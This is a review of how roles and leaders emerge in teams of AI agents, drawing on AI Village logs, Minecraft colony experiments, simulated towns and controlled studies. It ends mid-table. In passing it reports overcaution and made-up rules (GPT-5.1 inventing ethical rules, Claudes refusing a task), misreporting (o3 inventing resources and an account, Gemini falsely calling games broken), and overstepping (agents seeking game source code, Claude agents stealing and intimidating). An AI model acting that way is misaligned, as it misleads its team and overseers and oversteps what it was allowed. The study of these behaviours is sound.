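o3 sometimes tried to support its teammates. It was for a while the only agent without a shop in the shop contest, so it started helping its rivals. Tekofsky says the help was so ineffective that it would have made very efficient sabotage, though she thinks o3 was probably sincere. It was much better at persuasion. Besides winning the debates, it reliably won at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, when other people tested models on it. Skill at arguing may have helped o3 direct the team, but its teammates agreed to almost everyone's requests, so it may not have needed much.

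When Tekofsky wrote her review, GPT-5.2 had not shown o3's habit of inventing resources or its habit of abandoning goals. But OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 only in December 2025, so it had had much less time to go wrong than o3, which stayed for more than seven months. GPT-5.2 helped write the scripts that validated the January game. GPT-5.1 put unusual emphasis on ethics and made up ethical rules for itself. GPT-5.4 searched the history and re-checked donation totals, and GPT-5.5 wrote the schedules and plans for the showcase.

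Most of these jobs involved some kind of record-keeping, from o3's spreadsheets to GPT-5.5's schedules. That could be a habit of the model family, but o3's spreadsheets took time away from the goal, while Schiavo and the agents needed a schedule to run the event. The later part of this pattern is less certain because it rests on machine summaries.

### What the word counts measure

AI Village staff also analysed the language of 12 agents that had each run for two to 286 hours. OpenAI models ranked first on the style measures that staff highlighted. GPT-4o was the most positive, o3 had the most varied vocabulary for the amount it wrote, and GPT-5 was the most formal, with long sentences and no contractions.

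OpenAI models may have won all three measures by chance, as staff point out. Six of the 12 models came from OpenAI, so if each winner were picked at random, OpenAI would win all three 12.5 per cent of the time (one half cubed). A different OpenAI model also won each measure, which is odd if the cause is a family style.

The amount an agent talks is an even weaker guide to its role. GPT-4.1 was the chattiest agent apart from the short-lived o4-mini, but staff attributed this mostly to the scaffold and to how quickly each developer's servers responded. A faster model gets more turns per hour, so it has more chances to post. Gemini 2.5 Pro sent the most messages and words in total, partly because it was one of four agents that had run for more than 200 hours.

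### Gemini: explorer, reporter, helper

Gemini 2.5 Pro tried more tools and approaches than its teammates. It made the team's best art, recorded its first real podcast with text-to-speech software and managed to capture video of its screen. Tekofsky suspects that it explored so widely because it kept failing to press buttons and had to look for another way. The same habit made it give up easily. In the gaming week it declared about 20 games broken. One was an idle game, which largely plays itself, and Gemini had been doing very well at it.

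The word counts don't really support calling Gemini 2.5 Pro the Village's pessimist. Its share of negative words was barely higher than o3's and lower than Claude Opus 4.1's. The share peaked around 15 July 2025, when the shop contest ended, and most of the model's despair came in a few weeks. It affected the team through its claims about the software, which teammates believed.

Gemini 3 Pro persisted through setbacks without expressing distress, even when it misunderstood their cause. During the chess tournament, it noticed that its clicks took effect slowly and decided that a tired human must be pressing the buttons. It used the tool for requesting human help to ask that person to have a cup of coffee, then went back to its games. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro had also invented an explanation for similar trouble, but it decided that it was trapped and stopped working.

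The later Geminis have mostly taken supporting jobs, such as reporting on the second fundraiser and clearing unwanted entries from the showcase display. Gemini 3.5 Flash also sometimes showed good judgement that nobody acted on, as when it argued for training a larger model as leader.

### DeepSeek, Kimi and Grok

DeepSeek-V3.2 held the highest office of any agent in early 2026, but it did little day-to-day coordination. Tekofsky reports that some agents decided to vote for DeepSeek because it already had the most votes, which at least partly explains how a three-way tie became a landslide in the run-off. She concludes that the more agreeable agents follow whichever agent is leading, and worries that a well-behaved model could follow a badly behaved one in the same way. DeepSeek's other recorded roles had little to do with leadership. It accused GPT-5 of hiding an egg, and it posted monitoring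 updates every two minutes during the showcase.

Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 is the clearest case of one model both leading and following. It can evidently do either, depending on its training and instructions. In June 2026, the ordinary Kimi took instructions from a fine-tuned copy of itself. The copy had only a little extra training, but staff had told the team to follow it. The ordinary Kimi had mostly waited during the fundraiser, and was waiting for assignments again in November.

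Grok 4 hardly had a role. It wrote long blocks of text in its own memory but sent the shortest chat messages of any agent. It never managed to use its tools, so its record provides almost no evidence of how a Grok model that could use them would behave in a team.

### One copy and one history

The Village had only one persistent copy of o3, so it's impossible to tell whether o3 kept returning to its spreadsheets because of its training or its notes. Separating the two would require several copies with different histories.

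An agent's memory can strongly influence its behaviour. Tekofsky gives the example of an agent that has recorded 37 interface errors and then misclicks again. If a human explains that the interface is fine, the agent has to summarise notes with one line recording that explanation and 38 recording errors. Comparing model generations doesn't separate the effects of memory and training, because a new model starts without its predecessor's notes. GPT-5.2 may have behaved better than o3 because of its training, its short memory or both.

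Staff have sometimes tested copies of the agents that had no Village history. In the test where o3 invented a Twitter account, the Claudes either refused on ethical grounds or stopped at a CAPTCHA, while GPT-5 kept trying. Yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet had run the Twitter campaign for the first fundraiser. Tekofsky says fresh agents sometimes raise objections that the long-running ones don't share, and she isn't sure why. The Claudes' refusals therefore depended on something besides the model.

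A pattern is better evidence of a family trait when several models with separate memories show it. Most of the Claudes stayed on task although each had its own notes, so this is the most convincing family pattern in the Village. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 also gave their first blog essays the same title, about what it feels like to wonder if you are conscious, but they shared a chat, so one may have influenced the other. The changes in OpenAI's models are evidence against a fixed family role, because either training changed the family or the role came from the models' memories and not from the family.

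### GPT and Claude teams in games

Y Combinator's *Agents in Games* (2026) describes a test outside the Village. The startup investor and Olam Labs, which builds multi-agent environments for AI developers, put 50 copies of GPT-6.1 Sol into Minecraft, a game about gathering materials and building, for three hours. The agents' goal was to "build a thriving civilization", and they had a directory of everyone's names, a shared computer for files and private messages.

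The agents formed a hierarchy in the order of the directory. Ada became the leader, apparently just because its name came first. Other agents asked Ada for approval, and Ada wrote the colony's plan. All 50 agents ran on the same model, so the model can't explain why Ada led and the others didn't.

The colony did badly. The agents cut down almost every tree within reach in 90 seconds, and 22 of the run's 34 deaths came on the first night. Dead agents came back to life and lost only their equipment, but the colony became very cautious. After the third night, Ada told everyone to stop optional building and stay idle in lit shelters "until assigned short productive tasks". An agent called Ines kept a ledger of food requests, and in one message approved a single cooked cod for a hungry colleague. According to 凤凰网's *50个AI代理在《我的世界》建文明* (2026), a Chinese news report on the experiments, four agents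 spent 11 minutes deciding which one of them would be allowed to fertilise a wheat field.

Ten GPT-6.1 Sol agents also played against ten Claude Opus 5.5 agents in Bed Wars, a Minecraft game in which each team protects its bed and tries to destroy the other's. The GPT agents were more aggressive and used more complex tactics, while the Claudes mostly defended. When a faulty tool stopped the agents from breaking blocks, the GPT agents diagnosed the fault and told each other how to work around it. Some Claudes concluded that blocks couldn't be broken and gave up. Claudes in the Village had also given up when Gemini told them the interface was broken.

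In Mindustry, a game that combines factory building with defence against attack, GPT won six of seven games with 50 agents on each side. If the two sides were equally good, GPT would still win at least six games about 6 per cent of the time, so the result is suggestive but not conclusive. The game also runs in real time, which favours whichever model answers faster.

GPT-6.1 Sol organised itself around a leader in one game and apparently without one in another. The hierarchy formed in the survival game, which only GPT agents played. For the matches between GPT and Claude agents, 凤凰网 reports that the researchers compared the GPT side to a swarm, with finely divided tasks and constant messages. They thought the Claude side looked as though it had a single leader but reached agreement fairly democratically. ClawBeat's *50 AI agents tried to build a thriving Minecraft civilization* (2026), an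 AI-generated summary of a report by the technology site ZDNet, therefore oversimplifies when it describes GPT agents forming hierarchies and Claude agents forming democracies. It also describes GPT agents looking for the games' source code to gain an advantage, which the Claude agents didn't do.

The task also influenced which roles Google's newest models took. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes four agents with no assigned roles and one goal, to kill the Ender Dragon, the game's final enemy. One agent made tools and found the fortress and the stronghold, which leads to the dragon. Another gathered supplies and destroyed six of the ten crystals that heal the dragon. A third built the portal the team needed and planned the attack on the crystals, and the fourth built shelters and struck the final blow. The agents also recovered each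 other's belongings after deaths.

| | GPT-6.1 Sol colony | Gemini 4 Argon team |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 50 | 4 |
| Goal | Build a thriving civilisation | Kill the Ender Dragon |
| Running time | 3 hours | 27 hours 14 minutes |
| Messages per agent per hour | About 39 | About 2 |
| Deaths per agent per hour | About 0.2 | About 5.6 |

The Gemini team died 605 times and kept going, which is hard to reconcile with a tendency of Gemini models to give up. But its goal had a definite end and a known series of steps, while the colony had to decide what counted as thriving. Four agents also need far less coordination than 50, and the Gemini team could use shared memory instead of messages. The table shows that two teams of recent models divided work very differently in the same game, but it can't establish that Gemini models are bold and GPT models bureaucratic.

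### Towns of one family

The New York company Emergence AI ran simulated towns of ten agents each, with the same tools and starting rules, for up to 15 days. Four of the towns used models from a single family. Most of the figures below come from Fortune (2026). A second-hand account in Chinese, 虎嗅网's *AI社会实验* (2026), is the source for Grok's crimes and for the survival figures, except the length of the GPT run.

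| Town | Survival | Crimes | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | All ten, 15 days | None | 98% in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | All ten, 15 days | 683 | 55–85% alignment, with Grok |
| GPT-5-mini | None after 7 days | 2 | Not given |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | None after 4 days | 183 | 55–85% alignment, with Gemini |

The GPT-5-mini agents discussed plans for cooperating, but none earned the credits they needed to stay alive. Together with Ada's colony and o3's spreadsheets, this suggests that OpenAI's models organise work at the expense of doing it. However, GPT-6.1 Sol organised a great deal and beat Claude at Mindustry, so the habit isn't always a weakness. The near-unanimity in the Claude town is also consistent with Claude's behaviour in the Village, though agents from every family agreed readily there.

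Emergence AI's fifth town mixed all four families. According to 虎嗅网, the Claude agents there learned to steal and intimidate in order to survive, although those in an all-Claude town had committed no crimes. Both towns had the same rules and tools, so the Claude agents' good behaviour must have depended partly on the other agents around them.

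## Do roles and leaders emerge in controlled experiments?

An experimenter can start the same group with empty memory many times and change one thing between runs, which someone watching the Village can't do. Few researchers have done this with mixed teams that have no assigned roles. *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* (El Kandoussi, 2026) came closest to the Village's conditions.

### Seven models in one group chat

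El Kandoussi, an independent researcher, put seven models from four developers into a group chat: three of Meta's Llama models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and 20B, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3. All seven ran on one company's servers, so differences in speed or software can't explain differences in behaviour. In most runs the agents had to plan a food delivery app with a €50,000 budget and a three-month deadline, but they didn't build anything.

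The prompt gave each agent its label, such as Agent-A, described the setting as a group chat, and listed the other agents in it. It didn't mention roles, leadership or how to behave. El Kandoussi ran this baseline 21 times, then changed one feature at a time, for example by using copies of a single model or running each agent alone. The full set has 208 runs and 13,786 messages.

Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, checked every message for six kinds of behaviour. A label counted only if both judges applied it.

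| Label | What the message does |
|---|---|
| Small talk | Has fewer than 15 words and no real content |
| Process | Comments on the conversation itself |
| Leading | Assigns a task to a named teammate |
| Technical | Names at least two specific tools or technologies |
| Agreement | Names a teammate and agrees with it |
| Compensation | Responds to a teammate's crash |

A human coded 609 of the messages as a check. On the leading label, the human and Gemini reached a kappa of 0.80, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The check also showed that the judges had wrongly counted messages as responses to the crash when they simply tagged everyone, including the crashed agent, so El Kandoussi filtered these out.

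### How alike were the agents?

El Kandoussi gave each agent a profile made up of the shares of its messages that received each of the first five labels, then compared agents using the cosine similarity of their profiles. This is the sum of the products of two agents' matching shares, divided by the product of the two profiles' lengths. A profile's length is the square root of the sum of its squared shares. The similarity is 0 if two agents have no behaviour in common and 1 if they have exactly the same mix.

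Suppose Agent A assigns tasks in 30 per cent of its messages and agrees with teammates in 10 per cent, Agent B does the reverse, and their messages receive no other labels. Multiplying the two agents' shares for each label and adding the results gives 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.06. Each agent's profile has a length of √(0.3² + 0.1²), and multiplying the two lengths gives 0.1. The cosine similarity is therefore 0.06 ÷ 0.1 = 0.6, close to the average El Kandoussi found in mixed groups.

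If Agent C assigns tasks in 15 per cent of its messages and agrees in 5 per cent, its similarity to Agent A is exactly 1, even though A assigns tasks twice as often. So the measure can show that agents do different kinds of things, but it can miss that one agent directs far more than another.

| Group | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Seven models with neutral labels (baseline) | 0.56 |
| Eight copies of Llama 3.3 70B | 0.85 |
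| Seven models with their real names | 0.77 |
| Seven models, no list of teammates in the prompt | 0.56 |
| Seven models, no label for the agent itself | 0.68 |
| Seven models, empty prompt | 0.89 |

The gap between the mixed groups and the copies of Llama is much too large to be due to chance. However, El Kandoussi tested only one kind of same-model group, and copies of another model might have varied more.

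The gap also doesn't show that the agents worked out roles among themselves. Seven models with fixed habits would produce different profiles even if none responded to the others. El Kandoussi responds that the behaviour disappeared when agents were alone. Their messages received any of the five labels 4.2 per cent of the time, compared with 64.3 per cent in the group. But an agent on its own has no teammate to name, so it can't receive the leading or agreement label. A better test would move one model between groups and see whether it assigns fewer tasks when another agent is already assigning them.

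Telling agents who else is here, the title's second question, mattered less than the title implies. Removing the list of teammates left the similarity at 0.56, and removing the agent's own label had no statistically clear effect. The profiles became alike only when El Kandoussi removed both. An agent can presumably learn who its teammates are from the chat.

Using real model names made the agents behave more alike. All of them became more technical, and they assigned fewer tasks and agreed with each other less. No model became dominant. A name such as "GPT-OSS 120B" reveals both the model's developer and its size, so it's unclear which of these caused the change. Village agents normally appear under their model names, which may make them behave more alike than they would under neutral labels, but their separate memories could make them differ more.

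In *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026), agents working on the Wason task, a logic puzzle about testing a rule, bid from 1 to 5 for the next turn to speak. Their bids depended mostly on their model family. Agents bid only slightly higher than usual when they had the right answer and the majority was wrong. If mixed teams behave this way, the agent that gets to speak may just be from a model family that tends to bid high.

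The second result comes from *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026), a live deployment rather than an experiment. It ran six agents on Claude, Gemini, GPT and Gemma models for about twelve weeks. The agents grew more distinct from each other in what they wrote on their own initiative, but they kept sounding alike in their shared chat. El Kandoussi's runs had 11 rounds, or 20 in one series, so they can't show whether roles in a chat last for weeks.

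### When a teammate crashed

El Kandoussi also added an eighth agent certain to fail. It ran on a version of DeepSeek R1 that the server company had retired, so every call returned a notice that the model was no longer available, which the software posted to the group.

In the 21 baseline runs, the other agents responded to the crash 13 times. Eight times they only noted that the agent was missing, twice they took over its work, and three times they gave its work to another agent. All 13 responses came from six runs, so nobody responded in the other 15. Fewer than one in 100 of the roughly 1,500 baseline messages dealt with the crash.

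The rate rose from about 0.6 responses a run to 2.4 when the agents had real names, perhaps because they could then refer to DeepSeek by name. It rose further, to 3.5, when El Kandoussi shuffled the order of the agents. A shuffle doesn't change how much the group needs the missing agent, so the response may depend on details such as who speaks just after the notice.

Some of the responses were also fairly minor. In one of El Kandoussi's examples, a Llama 4 Scout agent thanked a teammate for the "heads up about the model decommissioning" and promised to look at the recommended alternatives. El Kandoussi concludes that groups have some built-in fault tolerance, but the baseline is a poor reason to rely on it. The Village agents that took over Claude Fable 5's work at the 2026 showcase had a clearer reason to act because guests were coming that evening.

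### Five leaders in 707 runs

El Kandoussi found larger differences in how often models assign tasks than chance would produce, but that comparison doesn't measure how often a group ends up with one leader. The best figure for that comes from same-model teams. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave copies of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B long technical tasks, such as writing fast code for graphics chips or completing formal proofs. Each agent usually had 12 hours and its own computer. The teams shared a forum and had no roles or manager.

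The researchers analysed 707 of these runs, which had 2 to 32 agents each and almost 167,000 posts in total. In 149 runs, agents gave at least eight instructions to named teammates. One agent gave most of the instructions throughout the run in only five of those 149 (3.4 per cent), or 0.7 per cent of all runs.

The most directive agent in a run typically gave about a third of the instructions, but chance alone can produce a similar share when there are few instructions. If ten agents were equally likely to give each of eight instructions, the busiest would give about 30 per cent of them on average. A third would be further above chance in a run with dozens of instructions.

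The setup may have discouraged leaders. The prompt told agents that they were "independently attacking this exact task". Each could submit its own solution, and the best one set the team's score, so an agent could do well without directing anyone. Village agents often share one event or fundraiser, which gives them more reason to assign jobs, so the rate of 0.7 per cent shouldn't be applied to them.

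### The agent that ran a relay

Wang and colleagues read one of the five runs in full. Five agents were trying to find the source of groundwater pollution from readings at monitoring wells. An answer consisted of nine numbers, including the source's position and concentration, and each agent could submit one every two minutes.

About an hour and 25 minutes in, agent_4 found a much better region to search. Eight minutes later, agent_2 was the first to organise the follow-up. It thanked agent_4, told the team which settings to hold fixed, and divided up the rest of the search. Over the following five hours, it declared some directions closed to everyone. When two teammates disagreed about one direction, agent_2 announced what each result of a single test would mean, then ran the test.

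Later, while the team was improving its answer in small steps, agent_2 queued the steps, assigned each to a named teammate, and changed the queue as results came in. Its teammates cited its posts as their plan, and one withdrew its own theory when agent_2's turned out to be right. According to the submission logs, the teammates did carry out the steps they reported. Agent_2 gave 31 of the run's 56 instructions.

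It then told agent_4, which had made the original discovery, to stop submitting and wait. Agent_4 cut its submissions by more than half. About 50 minutes later, agent_2 took over the step agent_4 had been waiting to try.

The team finished fourth of ten teams of the same size on this task. Its best score rose from 60.3 to 67.9 while agent_2 was coordinating, and then to 73.05 in about as many hours without its coordination. Improvements usually get harder as a search goes on, so the leadership may have helped, but the team could clearly make progress without it, as the Village team did without its fine-tuned leader.

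Like o3, agent_2 gave most of the orders and kept an important job for itself. But agent_2's orders, unlike o3's, referred to real results that its teammates could check.

### Dividing work without a leader

Teams without leaders still found ways to divide up work. Wang and colleagues found that in 86 per cent of runs on the groundwater task, agents began announcing experiments before running them so that teammates wouldn't duplicate them. Once one agent did this, 88 per cent of its teammates followed. On most other tasks, at most a fifth of the teams adopted the practice.

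The announcements only partly prevented duplicated work. In two runs where the researchers could match announcements to submissions, agents reserved something new and tried it within two minutes in 43 per cent of announcements. In a third of announcements, they named something a teammate had already tried.

Agents divide work more effectively when they can see what others have finished. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) compared several ways of organising a team. In one, a coordinator assigned all the roles. In another, the agents took turns in a fixed order, each reading the finished work of those before it and then choosing a role or sitting the task out. A judge model rated the results from 0.25 to 1.

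| Model behind the team | Coordinator assigns roles | Agents choose in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.767 | 0.875 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.738 | 0.829 |
| GLM-5 | 0.713 | 0.800 |

Taking turns was better with all three models. In a smaller trial with GPT-4.1-mini, agents that chose their roles all at once did worst, scoring 0.503 compared with 0.724 for taking turns, because they duplicated each other's roles. They could read the roles from earlier tasks, but not what their teammates were doing on the current one. Village agents are somewhere between choosing all at once and taking turns, since they can read each other's announcements.

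Letting agents choose their own roles didn't always help. In another of Dochkina's tests, teams of GLM-5 agents did better with fixed roles (0.574) than with roles they chose (0.519), while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly better with chosen roles. Eight agents came up with 5,006 different role names during the experiments, which suggests that they were naming the task at hand and not settling into lasting positions.

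Longer runs may allow real specialisation, even among copies of one model. Anthropic asked 45 identical agents to look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects, giving them the same prompt and a shared forum. The agents built their own tools and came to specialise in particular kinds of flaw as they accumulated different experience. A team therefore doesn't need a mix of models for specialists to emerge.

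### The agent everyone writes to

*SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found leaders much more often because it defined them differently. An agent counted as an emergent leader if it received more than 1.5 times the average number of messages. The experiments split the data for a calculation among 2 to 100 copies of one model, so that no agent could solve the problem alone.

This kind of leader collects information and may never give an order. In one successful run, five agents had to calculate an average. They sent their partial results to Agent 0, which worked out the answer and sent it back, and everyone submitted it within four rounds. Nobody had appointed Agent 0, but the lowest number is an obvious choice when the agents are otherwise identical. The GPT colony in Minecraft had likewise organised itself around the first name in its directory.

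The emergence wasn't wholly spontaneous either, because some prompts suggested setting up a coordinator. One example was, "Can you identify a leader to collect and compare results?"

| Type of task | Runs with a leader | Success with a leader | Success without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combine partial results, such as finding the largest number | 27.5% | 56.8% | 62.1% |
| Exchange data with neighbours | 21.8% | 23.5% | 59.0% |
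| Reorganise all the data, such as sorting it | 23.8% | 0% | 33.3% |

Liu and colleagues think the leader becomes overwhelmed on the hardest tasks because it has to process everyone's data. That is plausible, and it would explain why a leader does little harm when each agent has only one number to report. But the researchers didn't assign leaders at random, so teams may have turned to a central agent because they were already struggling. Larger teams also failed more often, and if they were also more likely to form leaders, team size could explain some of the gap.

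How the agents communicate could also distort the comparison, because some teams could only broadcast messages to everyone. In a broadcast team of five or more, no agent can receive more than 1.25 times the average number of messages, so no agent can count as a leader under this definition, even if one gives all the orders.

The success rates in the table imply that about a quarter of the hardest runs succeeded overall, but the best of the three models, DeepSeek-V3.1, averaged 12 per cent on those tasks in the main results. The leader analysis therefore probably covers an easier selection of runs, so its success rates of 0 and 33.3 per cent are probably not typical.

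### Does it help to appoint a leader?

If struggling teams are more likely to choose leaders, comparing teams with and without leaders may not show how leaders affect performance. Experimenters can avoid this problem by appointing the leader themselves. Wang and colleagues replaced the forum with a manager that assigned work to nine other agents. On three tasks, these teams did worse than both leaderless teams and agents working independently. On the groundwater task, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, below the leaderless teams' average of 76.5.

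However, this experiment changed two things at once. The workers could no longer talk to each other, and they had to wait for the manager's next assignment. It shows that forcing all communication through one agent does harm, but a leader who posts in a shared chat, as in the Village, might do less.

Anthropic tried three prompts on its game-building swarms, which kept their forum and code repository throughout. The first told agents to form teams and work together. The second listed the teams to form, such as core programming, artistic direction and play testing. The third named one agent chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it. The prompts made little difference, but all the games were bad, so a modest benefit from leadership might not have been visible in them.

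Kwak (2026), in *Leadership as Coordination Control*, asked under what conditions a leader should help. Three agents with the same model first answered a question independently. The leader was a set of rules that decided what happened next, and Kwak based three versions on theories of human leadership:

- A transactional leader accepts answers or sends them back for correction.
- A transformational leader announces a shared goal and gives each agent a different line to explore.
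- A situational leader reopens the discussion if the agents disagree and otherwise closes it.

Kwak tested each version with three models on four sets of questions and compared it with a simple majority vote on the agents' first answers. Only two of the 36 comparisons showed a significant gain, both with Llama 4 Scout on questions about social norms. On those questions, accuracy was 42.7 per cent with the majority vote, 48.3 per cent with the transformational leader and 51.3 per cent with the situational leader. Discussion without a leader reached 43.3 per cent, and only the situational leader was significantly better than that.

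A leader can correct a wrong first vote, but it can also talk the team out of a right one. Kwak expresses the net gain over the vote as:

gain = P(vote wrong) × share of wrong votes repaired − P(vote right) × share of right votes spoiled

Across all the questions, the situational leader corrected 14 per cent of wrong votes and spoiled 4.1 per cent of right ones. It therefore corrected more votes than it spoiled only when the first vote was wrong more than about 23 per cent of the time. On the social questions, Llama's first vote was wrong 57 per cent of the time, well above that threshold, and the leader corrected 28.5 per cent of those errors.

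An unreliable first vote isn't enough for a leader to help. Gemma was wrong even more often on the same questions, but the leader repaired only 4 per cent of its errors. On hard maths problems, the situational leader made Gemma's team worse: the agents repaired 39 per cent of their wrong votes under the leader, compared with 76 per cent through ordinary discussion. Kwak proposes that a leader helps if the first vote is often wrong, the model can do better, and ordinary discussion doesn't already fix the problem. Kwak presents this as a hypothesis because only one of the 24 combinations of model and task met all three conditions.

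The rules themselves mattered, since a leader that chose at random among the same actions repaired under 1 per cent of wrong votes. Kwak also let a language model coordinate the team freely, which is closer to what happens in the Village. This lowered Gemma's accuracy by 5.7 to 8.3 points on all four question sets.

The strongest evidence in favour of leaders comes from a different problem, managing a shared resource. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026), agents harvested a resource that would run out if they took too much. Each round, they elected a leader from candidates who proposed policies. Elected leadership raised the group's welfare score by 55.4 per cent and its survival time by 128.6 per cent.

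These agents each wanted a large harvest as well as a lasting resource, so a common limit was useful in a way it wouldn't be for a team with one shared goal. Only the leader saw every member's true harvest, and it reported on the harvest to the group. It therefore gave the group a policy and information that the others lacked, while the manager in Wang and colleagues' study took away the workers' forum. The Village's elected leader, DeepSeek-V3.2, chose the week's project but had no such private information to share.

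### Who counts as a leader?

| Study | Models in one team | What makes an agent the leader |
|---|---|---|
| El Kandoussi | Mixed | No leader defined; counts tasks assigned to named teammates |
| Masumori and colleagues | Mixed | No leader defined; maps who addresses whom |
| Wang and colleagues | Same | Gives most of the instructions throughout the run |
| Liu and colleagues | Same | Receives over 1.5 times the average number of messages |
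| Dochkina | Same, apart from tests that swapped the model behind a quarter of the agents | Appointed to assign roles |
| Anthropic | Same | Named chief executive in the prompt |
| Kwak | Same | A set of rules outside the team |

Under these definitions, different agents could count as the leader of the same team. In the Village, o3 made far more requests than it received, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet received far more than it made. Of the two, o3 would be the leader if we counted instructions given, and Sonnet if we counted messages received. Liu and colleagues used messages received, but everyone in the Village receives every chat message, so requests received are the nearest equivalent.

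The same split appeared in OpenLife. The agent that others addressed most, sami, ran on Claude, while the one that addressed others most, liv, ran on Gemini. Sami was also the first agent in the group, which may explain its position better than its model does. Another agent, uro, ran on the same Claude model but didn't reach that position.

Neither study of mixed teams counted how often one agent directed the others for a whole run. The rate of five in 707 and the results for appointed leaders come from teams whose members all ran the same model and differed only in their instructions and experience. A mixed team might produce leaders more often if one family tends to give instructions and another to follow them, but El Kandoussi's profiles can't establish that.

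## Does mixing model families help or hurt a team?

El Kandoussi measured how differently the agents in a mixed group behave, which doesn't show whether a mixed team does better work. Other researchers have scored mixed pairs on puzzles with a right answer. On average these pairs did worse than two copies of their better member, and the result often depended on which agent spoke first or which job each one had.

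### Two halves of a maze

Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, gave two agents maps of the same six-by-six maze. Each map hid about half the squares, but together the two maps showed all of them. The agents had to talk to each other to reach the goal one step at a time, and a step counted only if both agreed to it. The researchers prescribed no message format, so the agents also had to work out how to refer to a square. In one failed conversation between two copies of Grok 3, one agent gave the row first and the other the column.

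A conversation could last up to 50 turns. A separate model then extracted the agreed route, and a program scored it:

score = (a − b) / a

Here a is the length of the shortest route and b is the distance still to go from the last valid position. A pair that stops two steps short on an eight-step route scores 0.75, and one that arrives scores 1.

The researchers tested 32 models alone before pairing them. Half were nearly perfect when they could see the whole maze. About a third did much worse when they had to combine two half-maps, and virtually all did worse still when they had to share the job with a copy of themselves. Small models distilled from larger ones tended to decline the most. Two copies of GPT-5 scored 0.99, while two copies of GPT-5 nano scored 0.38.

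Pairing lowers performance even when both agents run the same model, so the fair comparison for a mixed pair is with same-model pairs of each of its members. The diagonal of this table gives the scores of same-model pairs for four widely used models from different developers.

| First to speak | Grok 3 mini second | Gemini 2.5 Flash second | Claude Sonnet 4 second | GPT-4.1 second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
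| Grok 3 mini | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.55 |

Most mixed pairs scored between the two corresponding same-model pairs. Grok 3 mini was the best at compensating for a weaker partner. When it went first, it scored nearly as well with Gemini and Claude as with a copy of itself. It challenged wrong moves where other models might have deferred to a weaker partner.

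Gemini and Claude together averaged 0.77, about the same as two Geminis. They scored 0.86 when Gemini opened, higher than either same-model pair, but only 0.68 when Claude opened. Two Claudes scored low partly because they sometimes split up to explore separately, which the scoring program couldn't follow. At other times they got stuck asking each other to confirm the last move.

A mixed pair could also do worse than either same-model pair. Two copies of Grok 3 scored 0.41 and two copies of GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.39, but one of each scored 0.16 when GPT-4.1 mini went first.

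These comparisons vary both model family and ability. Four of the pairings come closer to isolating the effect of family, because the two small models in them are about equally good, scoring 0.36 and 0.39 when paired with copies of themselves.

| First to speak | With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | With GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

Each larger model did better with the small model from its own family, by 0.13 and 0.15. The same pattern held when the small model went first, although GPT-4.1's advantage was then small enough that it could be due to chance. Models from the same developer may describe a grid in similar ways, which would reduce misunderstandings. The comparison covered only two families, so mixing other families may do less harm.

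### The first message

The order mattered a great deal for two OpenAI models, o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1 mini. The pair scored 0.77 and reached the goal in 52 per cent of mazes when o3 went first, compared with 0.62 and 31 per cent when GPT-4.1 mini did.

When o3 sent the first message, it defined a coordinate system, gave its position, requested the information it lacked and proposed a first step. GPT-4.1 mini then adopted these conventions. When GPT-4.1 mini went first, it explained the symbols on its map but proposed no way of naming squares. o3 still suggested coordinates in its reply, but it partly copied GPT-4.1 mini's format. It also stopped trying to piece together the whole map and looked only for the next good step.

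Davidson and colleagues observed this copying but didn't test its cause. One likely explanation is that a language model writes whatever fits the text so far. By the time o3 replied, the conversation already had a style and a question to answer, and answering it was the natural continuation. The agents also tended to adjust the length of their messages to their partner's, which supports this explanation.

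The copying did harm because the agents skipped combining their maps. Conversations in which the agents planned more than three moves ahead averaged 0.75, compared with 0.47 for those that went step by step. Planning ahead helped only when the agents had first agreed on where things were. Stronger models also planned ahead more often, so part of the gap in scores reflects ability.

The remedy is to let the stronger model start. The researchers had o3 write the first message to a weak model, then replaced o3 with another copy of that weak model. This message substantially improved the result. o3 had seen only its own half of the maze at that point, so it couldn't have given away the solution. The later o3 joined a conversation between two weak models, the less it helped.

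An agent can therefore influence its team a lot without giving orders. Measures of leadership that count instructions would miss this influence, because o3's most useful contribution was a way of naming squares.

### Thirty-two more tasks

Mazes are only one kind of problem. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, used 32 tasks of three kinds: finding paths, answering questions about relationships, and solving puzzles with several constraints. They chose tasks that one agent could solve with all the information, then split the information between two. They tested eleven models from seven developers and defined the loss as:

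tax = score of one agent with everything − score of two copies with half each

The weakest models lost roughly half of their solo score, and the best models also lost some of theirs. Every model's score fell most on the path tasks and least on the constraint puzzles.

Failed conversations tended to include one or more of four errors. An agent stated something that neither half of the information supported, didn't ask its partner for a missing fact, answered without combining the two halves, or accepted its partner's answer without working it out again. Adding an instruction against each error to the prompt recovered 38 per cent of the loss (margin of error 14 points). So a good part of the loss comes from how the agents talk to each other, and developers can reduce it without a better model.

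Sun and colleagues tried only three mixed pairs, each with GPT-4.1 nano as the weak member.

| Strong partner | Two copies of the partner | Partner opens for nano | Nano opens |
|---|---|---|---|
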